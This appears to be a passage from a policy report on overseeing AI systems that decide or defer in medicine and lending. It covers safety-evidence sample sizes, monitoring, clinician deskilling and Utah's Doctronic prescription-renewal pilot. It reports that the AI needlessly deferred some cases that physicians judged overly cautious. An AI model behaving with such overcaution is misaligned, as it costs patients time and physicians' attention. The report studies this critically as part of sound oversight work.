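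Whether a random exception is acceptable also depends on how it changes the decision. The eye clinic may reasonably examine a random selection of the patients it would otherwise send home, but it must not send high-risk patients home at random to find out how many lose their sight. Exceptions can also endanger people who never agreed to take part, as would happen if a court randomly released defendants it considered violent. In medicine, randomising patients' care will often count as research and need approval from an ethics committee.

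Refusing to make any exceptions also harms people, because creditworthy newcomers will keep being declined and nobody will notice the mistake. Where exceptions are unacceptable, an organisation can sometimes learn from existing differences in how its employees decide. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 100 applications to each of two underwriters. The strict one approves 60, of which 4 default, and the lenient one approves 80, of which 8 default. If the lenient underwriter would also have approved everybody the strict one did, the 20 extra approvals produced about 4 extra defaults, a rate of 20%.

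*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes another approach to evaluating predictions of patients' neurological recovery. Treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery anyone can observe. The paper scores predictions against the outcome where it is known, and otherwise compares them with experts' guesses about what would have happened. These guesses are weaker evidence than outcomes because the experts may share the beliefs that led to the original decisions, but they may be the best evidence available when the outcome is unknown.

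### How many cases a safety claim needs

Rare harm requires far more cases than most pilots include. If a system has done no serious harm in n independent cases, the highest harm rate r that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For a large n, r is roughly 3/n.

| Independent cases without serious harm | Harm rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
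| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The organisation has to count the cases separately for each action. If a pilot of 250 cases is split evenly between five actions, each action is tested on only 50. A supplier's total can therefore make a rarely used action seem much safer than the evidence shows.

The cases must be independent, so 250 renewals for 25 patients provide less information than 250 renewals for 250 patients. The organisation must also detect harm when it occurs. If follow-up finds only half of all serious harm, the upper limit on the plausible rate after 250 cases with no detected harm doubles to 2.4%. A single harmful case among the 250 raises the limit from 1.2% to about 1.9%, and the organisation would then need about 400 cases in total, with no further harm, to return to 1.2%.

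### Measures and rules for each action

| Measure | How to calculate it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of use | Share of cases in which the system takes the action | A sudden change, perhaps from faulty data |
| Overrides | Share of the system's actions that experts reverse, and how many reversals proved right | A rate near zero, which may mean that nobody is checking |
| Needless deferrals | Share of deferred cases in which the expert did what the system would have done | Easy cases that take up experts' time |
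| Harm after direct decisions | Number of harmful outcomes divided by the number of decisions followed up | A rate above the limit set in advance |

To measure needless deferrals, the system has to record what it would have done without the expert. A high share of needless deferrals doesn't always mean that the system defers too much. With the eye clinic's original losses, the system alone would discharge a patient with an 8% risk of disease. The expert agrees in about 88% of such cases, but her review is still worthwhile because of the disease she finds in the others.

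Caetano and colleagues recommend monitoring vulnerable groups separately and stress that a named person must be accountable for acting on the results. An Australian Royal Commission examined at least two cases in consumer lending in which errors in automated systems persisted for a long time because no accountable person noticed them or took adequate action.

The organisation should write down the rules for widening or withdrawing an action before it sees any results. Otherwise a manager who has already announced the launch can always find a reason to continue. Suppose the eye clinic lets the system discharge patients directly, expects to miss the disease in 1% of them and will tolerate at most 2%. It follows up 800 discharged patients and agrees on these rules:

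- With 9 or fewer missed cases, it widens the action to another site, because it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%.
- With 10 to 13, it changes nothing and follows up more patients.
- With 14 or more, it goes back to having an expert approve each discharge. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen only about 3% of the time.

A rule that permits no harm would be wrong for this clinic, which expects 8 missed cases among the 800. Such a rule suits actions that should almost never cause serious harm, but it is stricter than it looks, because a system that harms one person in 1,000 has only a 29% chance of completing 1,250 cases without harming anyone. Restarting the count after each failure makes the test too lenient, because even a system that harms 1% of people will eventually complete 250 cases in a row without harm if the organisation keeps trying. The count should therefore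 restart only after a real change to the system.

Suspending an action requires less evidence than widening its use. A single death may reveal little about the rate of harm, but it is enough reason to stop the action while somebody investigates. If the organisation bought the system, its contract should require the supplier to report problems and correct them promptly.

### Loss of skill

Withdrawing an action from the AI system returns the work to experts, who may be out of practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced growth-detection software in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres used the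 software only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the software was introduced.

| Examinations | Number | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points in unaided examinations has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less attentive when the software was off. If so, some trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with unaided doctors whom AI had already made worse. In Poland, the software seemed to add about 3 points compared with unaided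 examinations in the same months. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, although that difference could be due to chance.

Other explanations are possible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of examinations nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The extra patients came partly from waiting lists, after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so they may have differed in ways that the researchers did not measure. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly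 changed.

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using similar software. Its measure was the number of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

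| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after using the software as before, so they had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from it. The small fall among the experienced doctors could easily be due to chance, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include a true fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did fewer than 20 examinations in the last period.

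The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using the software. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, although doctors may have improved during that time for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill in medicine only in the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to letters about their work, said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

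In one of those letters, published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of practice is acceptable. Doctors who have reliable software may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on examining the whole bowel or choosing the next step. This shift becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off.

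A hospital should therefore record how well its experts do unaided before the system arrives, since it cannot reconstruct this later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, it would need roughly 800 unaided examinations before and 800 after, far too many to assess one doctor. If the AI is helpful, practising without it may leave patients worse off, so some of that practice could use simulations or old images.

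The way a system divides cases can make the problem worse. A method that tracks the expert's recent accuracy, like that of Mou and colleagues, sends her fewer cases when her accuracy declines, which leaves her with even less practice. Systems that settle all the easy cases may have a similar effect on trainees, who normally learn from those cases before seeing hard ones. A designer can prevent this by reserving a random share of ordinary cases for people to decide unaided. The designer can also compare the system's results with these recent unaided decisions to judge whether the system is still worth using.

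## A worked case: prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to ask an AI system to renew a prescription. Doctronic, the company that built it, also sells video appointments with doctors. Renewals look like good candidates for an AI to decide directly, because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the dose. But a renewal can do harm if the patient's health has changed since then.

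Utah law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an exemption. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set a rule aside for a limited trial if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. Despite its title, it is the actual contract, which officials and the company signed in October 2025. The state's licensing division promised not to take action over unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. The office or the company can end the contract at any time.

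### What the system may do

| Kind of action | What the contract provides |
|---|---|
| Direct decision | Renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, if the drug is on a list of 192 |
| Data acquisition | Verify the patient's identity, read a photograph of the label or bottle, fetch the pharmacy record, and ask about the patient's health |
| Deferral by the system | Pass the case to a physician if it is complex, falls outside guidelines, raises a safety concern or contains conflicting information |
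| Deferral at the patient's request | Pass the case to a physician at any point |
| Deferral at the pharmacist's request | Pass any AI-generated renewal to a Doctronic physician |
| Excluded | New prescriptions, changes to treatment, and controlled substances |

A patient first proves her identity through an outside verification service and sends a photograph of an old label or the pill bottle. Software reads the name, drug and dose. The system then queries Surescripts, an American network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, and defers the case if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Finally, it asks why she takes the drug, how well it works and whether she has side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, symptoms, and recent illnesses and laboratory tests.

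The order makes sense because quick checks that could end the request come before the long interview. But the pharmacy record can confirm little beyond the drug and dose. For everything else, the system relies largely on the patient's account, and patients may not know that their kidney function has declined.

If the system cannot identify the patient or read the label, it tells her that it can't help and gives her only an email address for technical support. She could run out of medicine because of a smudged label, so passing her to a physician would be a safer default.

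The contract also mentions safety thresholds for deferral and a maximum number of renewals before the patient has to see a clinician, but it gives no figure for either. It doesn't set a price for deferred cases. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and $39 for a video appointment. If deferred patients have to pay for an appointment, some may give up, and the company would earn more by deferring a case than by settling it.

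The original list also put drugs with very different risks under the same rules. It included vitamin C and melatonin as well as apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. Renewing apixaban wrongly could put someone in hospital, while a needless vitamin C renewal wastes a little money.

### From full review to sampling

| Phase | Cases, as signed in 2025 | Physicians' review |
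|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later renewals | 5% to 10% each month |

Fierce Healthcare's August 2026 article *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but that figure fits phase three. The contract differs from the article on phase two and is the better authority. The state also told its medical board in April that clinicians must review each phase-two prescription soon after the system issues it, and the office's later list of amendments includes no reduction in review.

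The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed when phase two begins. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. In January, Becker's had already described a threshold of 250 for each class, so the signed text may never have matched what officials intended.

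The new rule is a clear improvement. Under the old one, 250 patients with one renewal each would have averaged 1.3 prescriptions per drug. The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes, including one of five drugs that prevent clots. If the office uses these classes as its groups, physicians will review 250 prescriptions in that class, or about 50 per drug, before the system can renew any of them alone. Even if all 250 cases are harmless, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. The rule also counts prescriptions instead of patients, so some of the 250 may come from the same patient and not be independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is "off the charts".

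The contract lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but it sets no threshold for moving to the next phase. The office says that clinical pilots normally must reach a numeric agreement rate before review becomes lighter. Without a published threshold for Doctronic, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision to advance was based on the results.

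Phase two also needs a deadline for the reviews, which the contract doesn't set, because a patient may already be taking the drug when a physician spots a mistake. Allowing only 30-day renewals during this phase would limit the harm from a late review.

Sampling in phase three will reveal common problems better than rare ones. Suppose the system issues 1,000 renewals in a month and 10 are wrong. A random 5% sample would miss all 10 about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would miss them about 35% of the time. Reviewing a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs would make better use of the same physicians' time.

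In July, the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The pilot was still in phase one in August. Its first 12 months ended in October, and the office must decide on any extension.

### Results after five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The table scales the percentages in Fierce Healthcare's account to 1,000 requests, so its numbers are not actual counts.

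| Result | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| System proposed a renewal | 720 |
| ...and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| ...and only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| ...and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| System deferred the case | 280 |
| ...and the physician agreed | 193 |
| ...and the physician called this overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals, and either the first or the second physician agreed with 97%. When first physicians didn't agree, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that the renewal was safe, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

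The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor. A second physician looked at a case only when the first had not agreed with the system, so the second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. Doctronic could correct this by also sending a second physician a random sample of the cases where the first physician agreed.

The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the AI and the physician could agree and both be wrong. Automation bias may have raised agreement further if the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view.

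All the reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic, which has an interest in the result. The State of Utah has started an independent review. *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, but gives no figures.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget reports the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The precision of the 97% figure depends on that number. If it came from 100 proposed renewals, the true rate could plausibly be from about 91% to 99%. With 1,000, the range would be about 96% to 98%.

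These results are still more useful than the earlier figure. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that state officials had cited company data in which the AI matched doctors in more than 99% of cases. The contract refers to a study, whose authors include both of Doctronic's founders, in which treatment plans matched in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. Treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable, so that study could not show how well the system would handle renewals.

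The needless deferrals take up patients' time and physicians' attention. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. The state welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. If Doctronic does tune the system, some of the 193 justified deferrals might become renewals along with the 87 needless ones. Physicians would then need to review the new version from the beginning, but the contract has no rule for restarting the count after an update.

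Evidence about safety is thinner. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents. The company had rated the AI's disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system had found weaknesses that the office considered unlikely to harm typical users. A physician had authorised every renewal, so these results come from the AI and physicians together. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about features such as round-the-clock access and support for several languages.

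### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They complained that they had learned of the system only after it went live. They also argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and to check whether the drug still works. Without that review, they warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians raised a similar objection to any renewal that a physician doesn't review at the time.

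The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, leading to many changes. It invited the Board to help review the results and future proposals. It also said that the Board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. Doctronic told Axios that it was following the process as designed.

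The state's reply is convincing about phase one, when suspension would have stopped a system that could not yet issue renewals on its own. It is less convincing about the later phases, when patients will receive drugs before a physician looks at the case, if one ever does. The Board may have compared the system with an ideal renewal. The office argues that covering clinicians often work through queues of requests with little individual review, although it concedes that national data on this are limited. A useful comparison would put ordinary and AI renewals through the same independent check.

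Later events have supported the complaint about consultation more than the others. The office later proposed new rules for several drugs in response to concerns from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. If it had asked them before launch how each renewal could go wrong, it might have found these hazards then. The office has since set up a working group with the Board.

### Three options for health records

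The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full health record. A pharmacy record shows which drugs the patient has collected. A full health record can also contain blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and a note that another doctor recently stopped one of those drugs.

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do |
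|---|---|
| A: hard requirement | Obtain the record, or hold a free video appointment with the patient, before the AI may renew |
| B: soft requirement | Recommend one or the other on the first or second visit, and record the reason if the patient declines |
| C: no new requirement | Continue as before |

The office recommended option B. It argued that the drug list already left out the medicines for which records matter most, and that physicians were reviewing every renewal in phase one. It also argued that other services renew drugs with equally little information. For example, a Utah pharmacist may give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own file. Finally, it argued that the pilot would produce useful data, including patients' reasons for declining to share their records.

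The first reason is weak. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and the memorandum itself gives kidney tests for metformin as an example of useful information in a health record. Physicians' advance review will end with phase one, and even before then it can't replace a missing record if the physicians see only what the AI has gathered. The office partly concedes the problem with the second reason. It accepts that missing records matter most in treating long-term conditions, which is what Doctronic does, and that a local pharmacist may know the patient.

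Access is a better argument for option B. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and many of these adults may therefore have no useful record to fetch. But option A would let them have a free appointment instead, so it would exclude only those who refused or couldn't attend one. The office doesn't estimate how many people that would be.

The state could test whether full records are worth requiring. For patients who agree to share theirs, a physician could judge the renewal first from the pharmacy record and the interview, then again with the full record. Information has no value if it never changes the decision, so Doctronic could leave the full record optional for drugs where the two judgments almost always match. Requiring it would be easier to justify for the other drugs.

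### Rules for particular drugs

The memorandum already proposes stricter conditions for some drugs.

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and invasive procedures, and defer after any "yes"; require current laboratory results on file; start with a 30-day supply; require a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that |
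| Methylprednisolone and prednisone, which are steroids | Never renew a short course automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, which lowers blood pressure | Require a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |

These rules replace one broad permission with separate conditions for each drug. They also fix a mismatch in the original action space, where the shortest renewal the system could issue was 30 days, although doctors often prescribe steroids for only a week or two.

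The rules still have gaps. Ticagrelor, which also prevents clots and can cause bleeding, is on the list, but the memorandum doesn't mention it. It would be safer to apply the bleeding questions to the whole class of drugs and let experts argue for exceptions.

It is also unclear how much of this is in force. The office's list of contract changes includes removing flecainide and butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence and is used in some headache medicines. The state's slides mention improved requirements for health records and a clearer process for certain drugs but give no details. Neither source confirms the bleeding questions or the laboratory results.

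### Responsibility for a wrong renewal

Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, even if the AI makes the decision alone, so the name on the label doesn't show that a physician considered the case. The office says the licensing standards for these physicians have not changed. But under the contract, the licensing division will not enforce several professional conduct rules against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber, though patients can still sue.

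Doctronic's terms of service made the position worse by stating that the company could not be liable for malpractice and capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memorandum called for removing the malpractice waiver and exempting renewals from the cap. The office now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure.

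Michelle Mello of Stanford University wrote an early commentary on the pilot, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She also warned that suppliers may substantially change a system after it is accepted, without the same scrutiny. The state now lists her as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group.

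Utah can waive only its own rules, so federal device law may still apply. Software that renews prescriptions by itself doesn't fit the FDA's exemption for software that advises health professionals. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Becker's reported in January that the FDA declined to comment and called the matter outside its purview.

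### How the design choices hold up

Physician approval before each renewal has the best support so far. The first physicians to review the system's proposed renewals wanted more information for about one in eleven, and in phase two those prescriptions would already have reached the pharmacy. Deferral by the system also looks worthwhile, because physicians agreed with about seven in ten of its deferrals. The contract doesn't require figures on deferral by patients or pharmacists until phase two.

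Limiting the system to existing prescriptions is sensible, but nobody has compared this limit with a wider or narrower one. Using a single list of drugs has worked worst, since within months the state had to remove two drugs and propose special rules for others. The results do not yet justify letting the system renew any group of drugs on its own. The state would first need an independent review with a published number of cases for each group, including some in which physicians had the full health record.

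Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another renewal system, from August AI, that also screens patients for suicidal thoughts. Nolla Health's system goes further and chooses new acne treatments, but only from eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will approve prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients in advance, then review those for the next 400 weekly. Nolla met with the Medical Licensing Board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the Board will oversee the reviews.
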